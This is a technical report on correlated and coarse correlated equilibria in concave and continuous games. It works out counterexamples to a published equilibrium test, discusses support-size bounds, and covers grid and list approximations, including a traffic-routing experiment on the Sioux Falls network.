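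Checking a proposed equilibrium with small support takes little computation, however hard it is to find one. If the mediator uses $k$ joint actions, a player hears at most $k$ different recommendations, so computing the player's regret takes at most $k$ maximisations. In a concave game, each of these maximises a concave function over a convex set, which is a standard problem. For finite games with $n$ players and $m$ actions each, Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, count at most $nm(m-1)$ inequalities and $nmk$ payoffs. With ten players, ten actions each and 100 joint actions in the support, the check uses at most 900 inequalities and 10,000 of the 100 billion payoffs in the full table.

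Mixing two distributions never gives a player more regret than the average of the two regrets, and can give much less, because the player has to use a single deviation plan against both. In Chicken, a mediator who always tells both drivers to swerve leaves each with a regret of 1, since driving on would raise a driver's payoff from 6 to 7. The two pure Nash equilibria have zero regret. Mixing all three distributions with equal weights gives the three-card scheme, which has zero regret, although the average of the three regrets is 1/3.

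### Constant deviations

Suppose that players have to decide before they hear anything. They can sign up to do whatever the mediator recommends, or they can decline and play one fixed action. The most that a player can gain by declining is the constant-deviation regret,

$$C_i(\mu) \;=\; \max_{b_i} \int \bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr]\, d\mu(a).$$

A distribution with $C_i(\mu) \le 0$ for every player is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Moulin and Vial introduced it in 1978 under the name "correlation scheme". Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2020), in *Equilibrium Design by Coarse Correlation in Quadratic Games*, trace the word "coarse" to Young and Roughgarden and also record the name "weak correlated equilibrium". They call the inequality a participation constraint. In the learning literature, constant-deviation regret is usually called external regret. Farina, in *Learning in games*,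 explains that comparing a player's history with constant replacements leads to coarse correlated equilibria, while comparing it with all replacements leads to correlated equilibria.

Obeying is not a constant plan unless the mediator always recommends the same action, so the argument about the sign does not apply to $C_i$. In three-card Chicken, both constant plans do 1/3 worse than obeying, so $C_i = -1/3$. A negative value means that the player strictly prefers committing to the mediator's recommendations over playing any fixed action. The condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium must therefore be $C_i \le 0$, since requiring $C_i = 0$ would wrongly exclude the three-card example.

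Every constant plan is a departure function, so $C_i \le R_i$ and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. The difference between the two regrets has a simple form,

$$R_i(\mu) - C_i(\mu) \;=\; E\Bigl[\max_{b_i} E\bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i\bigr]\Bigr] - \max_{b_i} E\bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\bigr].$$

Correlated regret minus constant-deviation regret is the value of the recommendation as information, which is what a player gains by replying to each recommendation separately instead of choosing one action for all of them. In the matching game it equals the variance of $m(x)$. When the mediator recommends $t$ and $3t/4$, the information is worth $3/64$ to player 1 and $1/12$ to player 2. Both players have correlated regret $1/48$, so their constant-deviation regrets are $-5/192$ and $-1/16$. Neither could gain by committing to a fixed action in advance, but both can gain by hearing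 the recommendation and then deviating from it. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

The constant test gives the right answer when the mediator draws the players' actions independently, because a recommendation then carries no information about the other players' actions and the two regrets are equal. This is why playing 1/2 was a best departure when the mediator of the matching game drew both numbers independently, and why one can check a Nash equilibrium against fixed actions alone.

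Hart and Nisan note that coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria also coincide when each player has only two actions. Always playing L changes the player's action only when the player hears R, so it amounts to a single switch from R to L. Correlated regret can still be larger than the regret against constant plans. Suppose a player gets 1 for matching an opponent and 0 otherwise, and hears L when the opponent plays R and R when the opponent plays L, half the time each. Either constant plan gains 1/2, while swapping the actions gains 1. Hart and Nisan define their approximate equilibria by constant plans, so when each player has two actions, the correlated regret of such an approximate equilibrium can be up to twice their ε. With three or more actions, a constant plan combines several switches, and losses from some can offset gains from others.

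Farina shows that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game keep their constant-deviation regret low over many rounds, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The joint distribution of their actions can still be far from a correlated equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ and player 2 chooses $y$, both from $[-1,1]$, with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$. The mediator recommends one of $(1, -1/2)$, $(1/2, 1)$, $(-1, 1/2)$ and $(-1/2, -1)$ with equal probability. Obeying the mediator earns each player 0 on average. So does every fixed action, because the opponent's recommendations average 0. But player 1 can infer $y$ from the recommended $x$ and play 1 or $-1$, whichever has the same sign as $y$. This earns $3/4$ on average, so player 1's correlated regret is $3/4$ even though the constant-deviation regret is zero.

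### A mistaken test for concave games

The term "correlated regret" comes from Fang, Deshwal and Yu (2025), *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium*, which defines it differently. In that paper, a coordinator such as a routing app doesn't know the players' costs and learns what to recommend by asking them how much they would save by departing. The paper describes the regret as the most a player could save by not following the recommendations, which would fit $R_i$. But its formula compares obeying only with fixed actions, and is $C_i$ when converted from costs to payoffs.

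Fang and colleagues then state a theorem about convex games, their term for what are essentially concave games written in costs. They claim that a distribution in such a game is a correlated equilibrium if and only if every player's regret, by their formula, is at most zero. This would greatly simplify the test, because one maximisation over a player's actions would replace a check of infinitely many departure functions, even when the mediator uses a continuum of joint actions. Every correlated equilibrium does meet the condition, since constant plans are departure functions and a player cannot gain from any departure function in a correlated equilibrium. The converse, as stated in the paper's first version of September 2025, is false.

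The following counterexample is worked out here and does not come from a published paper, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. Let both players choose from $[-1,1]$, with payoffs

$$u_1(x,y) = xy, \qquad u_2(x,y) = 0.$$

Each payoff is linear in the player's own action, so the game is concave. The mediator recommends $(1/2, 1)$ with probability one half and $(-1/2, -1)$ with probability one half. Player 1 gets $1/2$ in both cases by obeying. By always playing a fixed action $b$, player 1 gets $b$ in one case and $-b$ in the other, which averages 0. So $C_1 = -1/2$ and $C_2 = 0$, and by the theorem the mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

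Now let player 1 double each recommendation, playing 1 on hearing $1/2$ and $-1$ on hearing $-1/2$. The payoff is 1 in both cases, which is $1/2$ more than from obeying. No plan does better, since $xy$ never exceeds 1, so $R_1 = 1/2$ and the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. Player 1 learns the sign of $y$ from the recommendation, and this information is worth 1, the difference between the two regrets.

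### Where the proof fails

The proof of the false half starts with an arbitrary departure function $\varphi_i$. For each combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions, Fang and colleagues average $\varphi_i(a_i)$ over the recommendations $a_i$ that player $i$ might have heard alongside it, which gives $\bar a_i(a_{-i})$. They are right that this average is an available action, because the action set is convex, and that it gives player $i$ at least as high a payoff against $a_{-i}$ as $\varphi_i$ does on average, because the payoff is concave in the player's own action.

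By assumption, the payoff from obeying is at least that of the best fixed action. They then claim that the payoff of the best fixed action is at least that of $\bar a_i(a_{-i})$, by the definition of a minimum (a maximum, in payoffs). But the maximum is over actions that don't depend on what the others do, and $\bar a_i(a_{-i})$ does. In the counterexample, with the doubling plan, $\bar a_i(a_{-i})$ is 1 when $y = 1$ and $-1$ when $y = -1$. Its average payoff is 1 and that of the best fixed action is 0, so the step would require $0 \ge 1$.

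In general, player 1 also couldn't use the averaged action, because it depends on the other players' recommendations and not on player 1's own. If the mediator draws the actions independently, $\bar a_i$ is constant and the proof works, but it then shows only that a product distribution passing the test is a Nash equilibrium, which is true without concavity.

The theorem still fails if payoffs are assumed to be strictly concave in each player's own action, or concave in all the players' actions together. The matching payoff $-(x-y)^2$ satisfies both conditions, and the recommendations $t$ and $3t/4$ comfortably pass the constant test, but each player has a correlated regret of $1/48$.

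### Averaging regrets that can be negative

Fang and colleagues use the same formula to define an approximate correlated equilibrium. Given a list of joint actions, they choose the probabilities that minimize the players' average regret. They reason that regrets are non-negative, so a small average means that the players' regrets are close to zero. This would be true of $R_i$, since if $n$ players have an average regret of ε, none of them has more than $n\varepsilon$. But $C_i$ can be negative, so one player's negative regret can cancel another's positive one.

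A small change to the counterexample, again worked out here, produces this. Keep $u_1 = xy$ and let $u_2 = -y^2/2$, so that player 2 prefers to play 0. Suppose the list contains only $(1/2, 1)$ and $(-1/2, -1)$, with probabilities $w$ and $1-w$. Player 1 gets $1/2$ by obeying and at most $|2w-1|$ from a fixed action, so $C_1 = |2w-1| - 1/2$. Player 2 gets $-1/2$ by obeying and 0 by always playing 0, so $C_2 = 1/2$ for every $w$. The average of $C_1$ and $C_2$ is $|2w-1|/2$, which reaches its minimum of zero at $w = 1/2$.

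So the method would choose equal probabilities and report an average regret of zero. Player 2 could still gain $1/2$ by always playing 0, so the distribution isn't even a coarse correlated equilibrium, and player 1 could still gain $1/2$ by doubling. The regrets that Fang and colleagues plot in their traffic experiment follow the same formula, so a curve near zero there doesn't directly measure the gain from replying to each recommendation. They do at least plot each player separately, which avoids cancellation between players.

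### Earlier results that contradict the theorem

If the theorem were true, every coarse correlated equilibrium of a concave game would be a correlated equilibrium. Economists already had counterexamples. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2014) studies two-person quadratic games, including a duopoly in which firms choose quantities, where some coarse correlated equilibria give higher payoffs than the Nash equilibrium but no correlated equilibrium does. In these games a single concave function, the potential, tracks what each player gains by changing their own action, so correlated equilibria cannot improve on Nash.

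Dokka and colleagues give a numerical example in which two countries choose how much pollution to abate. If $q$ is the total abatement and $q_i$ is country $i$'s own abatement, country $i$ gets $q - 2q^2 - q_i^2$, which is concave in $q_i$. In the Nash equilibrium each country abates 0.1 and gets 0.11. This is also the only correlated equilibrium, by a theorem that Neyman proved in 1997. The coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff uses a fair coin to decide which country abates about 0.122 and which about 0.089. Each country then averages about 0.1106, and no fixed action does better. But a country told to abate 0.122 knows that the other will abate 0.089, and would rather abate 0.107. The correlated regret is about 0.0004, which is small, but the improvement over the Nash payoff is only about 0.0006.

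The gap is wide when the mediator cares about abatement instead of payoffs. With the same payoff functions, the coarse correlated equilibrium with the most abatement uses a fair coin to choose one country to abate about 0.306 while the other abates nothing. Total abatement is 53% higher than in the Nash equilibrium, and the countries' payoffs are about 35% lower. Signing up is still as good as any fixed action, so the constant-deviation regret is exactly zero. But once the chosen country learned the result of the toss, it would gain about 0.058 by cutting its abatement nearly in half, to 0.167. Averaged over both outcomes of the toss, the correlated regret is about 0.029, or 40% of what each country gets by obeying. The scheme would therefore work only if the countries made a binding commitment before the toss.

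Researchers on learning in games also knew the distinction. Gordon, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, write that in convex games low external regret leads only to a weak form of equilibrium, while low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium. Two months after the theorem appeared, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, defined a notion of regret for the same class of games that lies strictly between external and swap regret.

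## Approximating the distribution with finitely many joint actions

To compute the regret of a distribution, one first has to write the distribution down. In a finite game, that takes one probability for each joint action. With a continuum of actions, no finite list of probabilities is enough in general. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and divide the square of joint actions into a 10 × 10 array of cells. The hundred cell probabilities can be any non-negative numbers that add up to one, so describing them takes 99 numbers. A 1,000 × 1,000 array takes 999,999, and the count grows without limit as the cells shrink. Fang and colleagues call a general correlated equilibrium of a convex game intractable to compute or learn because it has infinitely many parameters.

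In the zero-sum game where both players choose from $[-1,1]$ and the payoffs are $xy$ and $-xy$, a pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when $x$ and $y$ both average zero, so two averages are enough to check. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2010) proved in *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* that no finite set of averages (means, covariances and so on) determines whether a joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium of the same game.

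This is because a correlated equilibrium has to satisfy a condition for each recommendation. If the mediator never recommends 0, the condition in this game is that the opponent's action averages zero given each recommendation a player can receive. Here is an equilibrium on eight joint actions that Stein and colleagues draw. The entries are probabilities in units of 1/51, calculated from their formula, which makes the probability of $(x, y)$ proportional to $1/|xy|$.

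| | $y=0.6$ | $y=0.4$ | $y=-0.4$ | $y=-0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.6$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| $x=0.4$ | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| $x=-0.4$ | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| $x=-0.6$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When player 1 is told to play 0.4, player 2 plays 0.6 with weight 6 and $-0.4$ with weight 9, which average to zero. The weighted average is also zero in every other row and column. These conditions determine all eight probabilities once one is known, so this equilibrium is not a mixture of two different ones. The same construction gives other equilibria that are not mixtures, with arbitrarily many joint actions, and a variant gives some whose probability is spread over line segments.

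Suppose that $d$ averages, including the total probability, determined whether a distribution is an equilibrium. An equilibrium that uses more than $d$ joint actions can be divided into $d+1$ pieces, which we can rescale separately. Keeping the averages fixed imposes $d$ equations on $d+1$ unknowns, so we can raise some pieces and lower others slightly, or do the reverse, without changing any average. Both results would be equilibria, with the original halfway between them. Every unmixable equilibrium would then use at most $d$ joint actions, which is false in this game for every $d$.

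### A weighted list

The usual way out is to use only finitely many joint actions. Fix a list $a^1, \dots, a^N$ and give each one a weight:

$$\mu \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,\delta_{a^k}, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $\delta_{a^k}$ is the point mass on $a^k$. The integrals in the definition of regret become sums, and once the list is fixed only the $N$ weights remain to be found.

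The list may have to be very long if it is meant to imitate a particular distribution. According to *Error estimates for deterministic empirical approximations of probability measures* (2025), the error of the best approximation by $N$ points in $d$ dimensions shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, unless the distribution is concentrated on a set of zero volume. The error is roughly the average distance one has to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. If two players choose ten numbers each, $d$ is 20, and halving the error takes about a million times as many points.

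A mediator doesn't need to imitate any particular distribution, though, because any one equilibrium is enough, and it may be very simple. In a concave game, Rosen's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, so a list with one joint action can be an exact correlated equilibrium. The choice of joint actions for the list matters most.

### Choosing joint actions that lie far apart

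Fang and colleagues choose the list before they learn anything about the players' payoffs. They look for $N$ joint actions that are as different from one another as possible, by maximising the smallest distance between any two of them:

$$\max_{a^1, \dots, a^N} \;\; \min_{j \ne k} \; \psi(a^j - a^k),$$

where $\psi$ is a convex measure of size. In their experiments it is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

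This optimization problem is hard because distance is convex, and a solver maximising a convex function can get stuck at a local peak. The paper rewrites the problem using the fact that the smallest of several numbers equals their total minus the largest sum obtained by leaving one out. (For 2, 3 and 5, the total is 10, the largest such sum is 8, and the difference is 2.) The total of the distances and the largest leave-one-out sum are both convex in the joint actions, so the objective is a difference of two convex functions. The convex-concave procedure, a standard method for such problems, replaces the convex function that causes the difficulty with its tangent at the current points, solves the resulting easier problem, and repeats. It settles at a stationary point, which may not be the best arrangement.

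The criterion ignores payoffs, so it can rank two lists of joint actions equally even when their regrets differ greatly. Suppose both players choose from $[0,1]$. The joint actions $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are as far apart as $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so the two lists rank equally. In the matching game, where both players get $-(x-y)^2$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are both Nash equilibria, and any weights on them give zero regret. With $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, each player always gets $-1$ but could get 0 by switching from the recommended action to the other endpoint, so both have a correlated regret of 1 whatever the weights.

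### Learning the weights from reported regrets

The coordinator then has to find weights without knowing the payoffs. In each round it proposes a weight vector $w$, and each player calculates how much they could gain by departing and reports that number privately. For this calculation, a player needs to know their own payoff function and the other players' listed actions, and has to solve one concave maximisation problem. The coordinator records the average of the reports. Fang and colleagues model this as an oracle that returns the true average, so they don't address whether players would report honestly.

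Since every query costs the players some effort, the paper uses Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for minimizing an unknown function with few evaluations. It has two parts, a statistical model of the function and a rule for choosing where to look next. The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown regrets as jointly normal, with a kernel $\kappa(w, w')$ that sets how strongly the regrets at two weight vectors should resemble each other. After $n$ queries, at $w^1, \dots, w^n$, with observed average regrets $\eta$, the prediction at a new $w$ has mean and variance

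$$\theta(w) = c(w)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\eta, \qquad \rho(w)^2 = \kappa(w,w) - c(w)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} c(w).$$

$K$ contains the kernel values between pairs of past queries, $c(w)$ contains those between past queries and the new point, and $\sigma$ is a noise parameter. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the observed regrets, and the variance is small near past queries and larger away from them.

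The method next queries the weight vector with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the regret there would fall below the lowest regret so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the lowest regret so far is 0.10. A candidate with a predicted regret of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has an expected improvement of 0.010. A candidate with a predicted regret of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of about 0.012, so the method tries it first even though its predicted regret is higher.

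The regret that players report in this scheme is the constant-deviation regret, which the paper's faulty equilibrium test treats as sufficient. For a fixed list it is

$$C_i(w) \;=\; \max_{b_i} \sum_{k} w_k \bigl[u_i(b_i, a^k_{-i}) - u_i(a^k)\bigr],$$

a maximum of functions that are linear in $w$, and therefore convex in $w$. The average over players is convex too, so it has no misleading local minima. The bracketed gains at the best $b_i$ also give a slope of $C_i$. Players who reported those $N$ gains, instead of only their weighted sum, would tell the coordinator which way to move the weights, and ordinary convex optimization could do the rest. A Gaussian process doesn't assume convexity, so the method has to discover from queries a shape that follows from the formula.

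### Traffic in Sioux Falls

Fang and colleagues tested the method on a standard benchmark model of the Sioux Falls road network, which has 24 nodes and 76 links. Each player has a fixed amount of traffic to send from an origin to a destination, and an action is a list of 76 flows, one for each link. The flows must meet the demand, respect the links' capacities and keep the player's total travel time at nominal speeds within a limit. Travel time on a link rises with the total traffic on it. With typical parameter values, compared with an empty link, crossing takes 15% longer at the nominal volume and 3.4 times as long at twice that volume. The paper divides each player's cost by the lowest cost the player could reach on an empty network, so a regret of 0.01 means the player could save 1% of that cost.

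They ran a two-player game with ten listed joint actions and a four-player game with fifteen. The lists contain 1,520 and 4,560 flows, respectively, but the learning problem involves only nine and fourteen free weights. For comparison, they repeated the learning with random lists, generated by optimizing a random linear function over the feasible flows. Averaged over ten runs, the regrets fell within relatively few queries, and the spread-out lists had lower regret than the random ones, by a factor of about ten in the four-player game.

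This is decent evidence that the choice of list matters, but weaker evidence for the rest of the method. The paper claims that Bayesian optimization has an advantage over other black-box methods, but the comparison doesn't test this, because both sides used Bayesian optimization and differed only in their lists. The curves show only constant-deviation regret, and the authors say they don't know how to bound the approximation error or how their way of choosing joint actions scales to high-dimensional dynamic games.

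### What a recommendation reveals

There is a more basic problem with short lists on a continuum. The derivation that follows is worked here and isn't in the paper by Fang and colleagues. Suppose that no player's action occurs twice in the list. A player who hears $a^k_i$ then knows that the mediator drew the $k$-th joint action, and so knows exactly what everyone else is about to do. The best departure is the best reply to those actions, and the correlated regret becomes

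$$R_i(w) \;=\; \sum_{k} w_k\, g_i^k, \qquad g_i^k \;=\; \max_{b_i} u_i(b_i, a^k_{-i}) - u_i(a^k).$$

The number $g_i^k$ is the most player $i$ could gain by deviating if everybody knew that $a^k$ had been drawn. It is never negative and doesn't depend on the weights. So $R_i$ is linear in $w$, and is zero for every player only if every joint action with positive weight is a Nash equilibrium.

With such a list, putting all the weight on the joint action with the smallest average $g_i^k$ across players gives the lowest average regret, and a mediator can't lower it by randomizing. A coordinator who could ask players for their correlated regret would need only $N$ queries to find that joint action, one for each joint action on the list, and no statistical model. If each of $n$ players has a correlated regret of at most $\varepsilon$, their gains add up to at most $n\varepsilon$ on average over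 the list, so at least one listed joint action is itself a Nash equilibrium to within $n\varepsilon$. Searching for a correlated equilibrium on such a list therefore amounts to searching for a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

In the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, the two gains at a joint action $(x,y)$ are $|y| - xy$ and $|x| + xy$, which add up to $|x| + |y|$. If no action occurs twice in a list, its total regret is therefore the weighted average of $|x|+|y|$. This is zero only when all the weight is on $(0,0)$, and it grows as the joint actions spread out. The table of eight joint actions above has zero regret because each action in it occurs with two different actions of the opponent. Changing those numbers in the fourth decimal place, so that no action occurs twice, raises each player's correlated regret from 0 to about 0.47.

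If a game has no pure Nash equilibrium, a longer list in which no player's action repeats cannot achieve a lower total regret than a single joint action can. In the game where player 1 gets $(x-y)^2$ and player 2 gets $-(x-y)^2$, with both choosing from $[0,1]$, the players' gains from deviating at $(x,y)$ add up to the larger of $y^2$ and $(1-y)^2$. This is at least $1/4$, so every list without repeats has a total regret of at least $1/4$. The game's mixed equilibrium uses only two joint actions, $(0, 1/2)$ and $(1, 1/2)$. It has no regret because player 2 is told to play $1/2$ in both cases and cannot tell which action player 1 was given.

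If player $i$ always receives the same recommended action, the correlated regret equals the constant-deviation regret. If player $i$ never receives the same recommendation twice, the linear formula applies. Real correlation lies between these two cases and requires recommendations to repeat. They repeat on a grid because each action of one player is paired with every combination of the others' grid actions.

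Fang and colleagues don't report whether any player's flow repeats across the joint actions in their lists. Their spacing rule discourages repeats, because a flow that two joint actions share adds nothing to the distance between them. If no flows repeat, the learned distribution has zero correlated regret only when every joint action it uses is a Nash equilibrium, no matter how close the plotted curves come to zero.

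### How often actions have to repeat

Under a continuous distribution, a player's recommendation can carry no information about the others' actions even though no recommendation ever occurs twice. For example, if the mediator of the $xy$ game draws $x$ and $y$ independently and uniformly from $[-1,1]$, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and player 1's recommendation carries no information about $y$. Now suppose the mediator instead uses a list of $N$ joint actions sampled from this distribution, with equal weights. As $N$ grows, the average of every continuous function over the list converges to its expectation under the equilibrium, and the constant-deviation regrets go to zero. But with probability one no number in the list repeats, so each recommendation determines the other player's action, and each player's correlated regret stays close to $1/2$.

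*Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) shows the same effect in finite games. Two players play matching pennies (each picks 1 or $-1$, and one wants to match while the other wants to differ), and each also names a label from 1 to $m$ that has no effect on payoffs. In one correlated equilibrium, the mediator gives both players the same random label and independently recommends 1 or $-1$ to each. But in a sample of $m$ joint actions from this equilibrium, about $m/e$ of the labels appear exactly once, and from any of those labels both players can infer what the opponent will do. With near certainty, at least one player can then gain $1/(4e)$, or about 0.09, by deviating.

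Sampling works well for coarse correlated equilibria. With $n$ players, $m$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, there are only $nm$ constant deviations, and slightly more than $2(\ln m + \ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ draws from the equilibrium are enough for some sample to exist in which no deviation gains more than $\varepsilon$. For two players with 1,000 actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 1,521 joint actions. For full correlated equilibria, each player has $m^m$ departure functions, and the same argument requires about 1.4 million draws, more than the million joint actions in the game.

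One common definition of an approximate correlated equilibrium would hide the problem, because it requires only that no single switch, from one recommended action to one other, gains more than ε. Babichenko and colleagues point out that this requirement is trivial when the number of actions is large. If the mediator draws one of $k$ joint actions with equal probability, and no player's action appears in more than one of them, then each recommendation has probability $1/k$. No single switch can then gain more than $1/k$ in any game, so the distribution meets the definition whenever $k \ge 1/\varepsilon$.

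Their remedy is to sample from an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player uses only roughly $(\ln n + \ln m)/\varepsilon^2$ of their own actions. Every finite game has such an equilibrium. Samples from it repeat actions often, so fewer departure functions matter. The resulting ε-correlated equilibrium uses on the order of $\log m\,(\log m + \log n + \log(1/\varepsilon))/\varepsilon^4$ joint actions. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (2013) also finds that a small sample is enough if it comes from an equilibrium of this kind. Finding the shortest list of joint actions for an exact correlated equilibrium is NP-hard, even in two-player zero-sum games.

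For two players, the bound is $\log^2 m/\varepsilon^4$. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) proves that some games need a list this long, up to a constant factor, when ε is not too small relative to $m$. Coarse equilibria need only $\log m/\varepsilon^2$. Halving ε therefore makes the list sixteen times longer for a correlated equilibrium and four times longer for a coarse one. The worst cases are zero-sum games whose payoffs are random signs.

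A rough count explains the fourth power. Suppose that a recommendation leaves a player facing $r$ equally likely actions of the opponent. If the payoffs are random signs, the best of $m$ replies gains about $\sqrt{\log m / r}$, so $r$ must be at least $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ to keep the gain below ε. Since this applies to both players, each action in use must appear with at least $r$ actions of the opponent, and each of those with at least $r$ in return, which makes at least $r^2$ joint actions. Most of the work in the proof is in handling unequal probabilities, which this count leaves out. The product of two approximately optimal strategies that each use few actions can already give a list of that length, so correlation doesn't shorten it in the worst case.

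A short argument, also worked out for this report, extends these results to smooth games on a continuum. Let two players each choose $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1 that change by at most $\delta$ when no number changes by more than $\delta$. A grid with five values for each number puts every action within 0.1 of a grid action, so moving off the grid can gain a player at most 0.1 more. The grid game has $m = 5^d$ actions for each player, and $\log m$ is proportional to $d$, so the length of the list grows with the square of the dimension instead of exponentially. The constants are large. For $d = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on the grid, the formula of Babichenko and colleagues gives about 18 billion joint actions, out of about $10^{70}$ on the grid, with a total regret of at most 0.2. Fairly short lists therefore exist even in high dimensions, but the proof doesn't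 produce them efficiently. Babichenko and colleagues did not know whether a polynomial-time algorithm could compute the sparse equilibrium they sample from.

### Storing a list or a program

A mediator can use a program that turns random numbers into a joint action, which can be far shorter than a list of joint actions. In the $xy$ game, the program "draw $x$, then draw $y$" gives an exact equilibrium with a continuum of joint actions, while any list sampled from it leaves each player a regret of about $1/2$.

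Researchers already store mixed strategies in this way. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) uses neural networks with random outputs, and describes an earlier method, DeepFP, that represents players' approximate best responses with generative networks. *DiffNash* (2026) gives each player a diffusion model, which turns noise into an action through a series of small steps. It trains the models with updates based on fictitious play, in which players respond to their opponents' past behaviour, and online mirror descent, in which they shift gradually towards actions that have had high payoffs. Both methods are designed to find Nash equilibria, and each player's network draws its own random numbers, so the players' actions are independent.

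Correlated play would need networks that share some randomness, but then a recommendation can again reveal the opponent's action. If two networks receive only the same random number, and different numbers always lead to different actions, each player can infer the number from their own recommendation and the opponent's action from the number. To prevent this, the players must also have private randomness, or the networks must map many random numbers to the same action.

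Checking a program is harder than checking a list. One can estimate a program's constant-deviation regret from samples, since it involves only averages over all draws. But the correlated regret depends on how the others behave after each exact recommendation, and on a continuum a program may never produce the same recommendation twice. Treating the samples as a list would give each player a regret of $1/2$ in the $xy$ game, where the true value is zero. Pooling similar recommendations is reliable only if the others' behaviour changes little between nearby recommendations, which the definition of correlated equilibrium doesn't guarantee.

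An intermediate option is a weighted list of product distributions, each made up of one mixed strategy per player. If two players each mix over 100 actions in every entry, ten entries require 2,000 probabilities and can cover 100,000 joint actions. Averaging the product of the players' mixed strategies over rounds of repeated play produces distributions of this form.

The choice of format matters less for how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, require algorithms to output a list of joint actions with their probabilities. They prove that in concave games, finding a sufficiently accurate list of limited length can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The result extends, through randomized reductions, to algorithms that output a fast sampling program instead, provided that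 the logarithm of the number of joint actions the program can produce is polynomial in the input size, so the number itself may be exponential. A program that prints $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ possible outputs, so every polynomial-time sampler meets this condition, although the accuracy at which the problem becomes hard depends on the bound on the number of joint actions.

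## Grids and moments in games with polynomial payoffs

A grid lists every combination of finitely many actions for each player, so recommendations repeat. Stein and colleagues developed two methods that use grids, one with a fixed grid and one that adds actions where players want to deviate, and a third that uses averages of the distribution instead. They applied the methods to polynomial games, in which each player chooses a number from $[-1,1]$ and every payoff is a polynomial in the players' choices. These games need not be concave. Polynomials can approximate any continuous payoff as closely as one likes, although a close approximation may need a high degree.

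Their main example has two players, who choose $x$ and $y$, and randomly selected coefficients:

$$u_1 = 0.554 + 1.360x + 0.596x^2 - 1.200y - 0.394y^2 + 2.072xy,$$
$$u_2 = -1.886 + 0.842y - 1.044y^2 - 1.232x - 0.108x^2 + 1.918xy.$$

The only correlated equilibrium is a point mass on $(1,1)$, where the players get 2.988 and $-1.510$, so each method's error is easy to see.

### A fixed grid

The fixed-grid method picks finitely many actions for each player without using the payoffs, then computes the payoffs of every combination and solves the resulting finite game as a linear program. The solution is an exact correlated equilibrium if players can switch only to actions on the grid. In the original game they can switch to any action, so one also has to bound how much they could gain by leaving the grid.

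Without a bound on the regret, an equilibrium of the grid game may be useless for the original game. If the grid has one action for each player, only one distribution is possible, and it is trivially an equilibrium of the grid game. If the grid consists of the midpoints of $d$ equal intervals, every action is within $1/d$ of a grid action. Moving to the nearest grid action then changes a player's payoff by at most the steepest slope of the payoff divided by $d$, which also bounds the regret.

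The example shows that the regret can shrink this slowly. With ten midpoints, the highest action on the grid is 0.9, and the grid game's only correlated equilibrium is $(0.9, 0.9)$. Player 1 would gain 0.436 by playing 1 instead. With 50 midpoints, the equilibrium is $(0.98, 0.98)$ and the gain is still 0.091.

A grid that includes both ends of the interval guarantees a much smaller regret. Suppose the grid has $d+1$ equally spaced actions, and the second derivative of each payoff in the player's own action is never below $-M$. Stein and colleagues prove in a longer version of their paper that the regret is then at most $M/(2d^2)$. Fix a recommendation and consider the player's expected gain as a function of the replacement action. If the best replacement lies between two grid actions, the slope of the gain is zero there. The nearest grid action is at most $1/d$ away, so the gain at that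 action is lower by at most $M/(2d^2)$. No grid action gives a positive gain, so the best replacement gains at most $M/(2d^2)$. In the example $M = 2.088$, and eleven actions guarantee a regret of at most 0.0104. The midpoint grid does worse because the best replacement is the end of the interval, where the gain is still rising.

### What a grid costs

If all the players' actions together have $D$ dimensions and the grid has $k$ points in each dimension, the linear program has $k^D$ probabilities. Two players who each choose one number from 50 values need 2,500 probabilities and 4,900 inequalities, which is easy to solve.

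The Sioux Falls traffic game of Fang and colleagues is far too large for a grid. Each player's 76 link flows must balance at 24 nodes. One of these 24 conditions follows from the others, so each player has 53 free dimensions and two players have 106. A grid with ten points per dimension has $10^{106}$ probabilities, and even one with two points per dimension has about $8 \times 10^{31}$. Capacity and travel-time limits rule out many of these points, but if only one in $10^{80}$ of the points in the ten-point grid remained, there would still be $10^{26}$.

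Greater accuracy requires even more probabilities. At the faster rate, halving the regret takes about $\sqrt{2}$ times as many points per dimension, which in 106 dimensions multiplies the number of probabilities by $2^{53}$, or about $9 \times 10^{15}$.

### Adding the actions that players want

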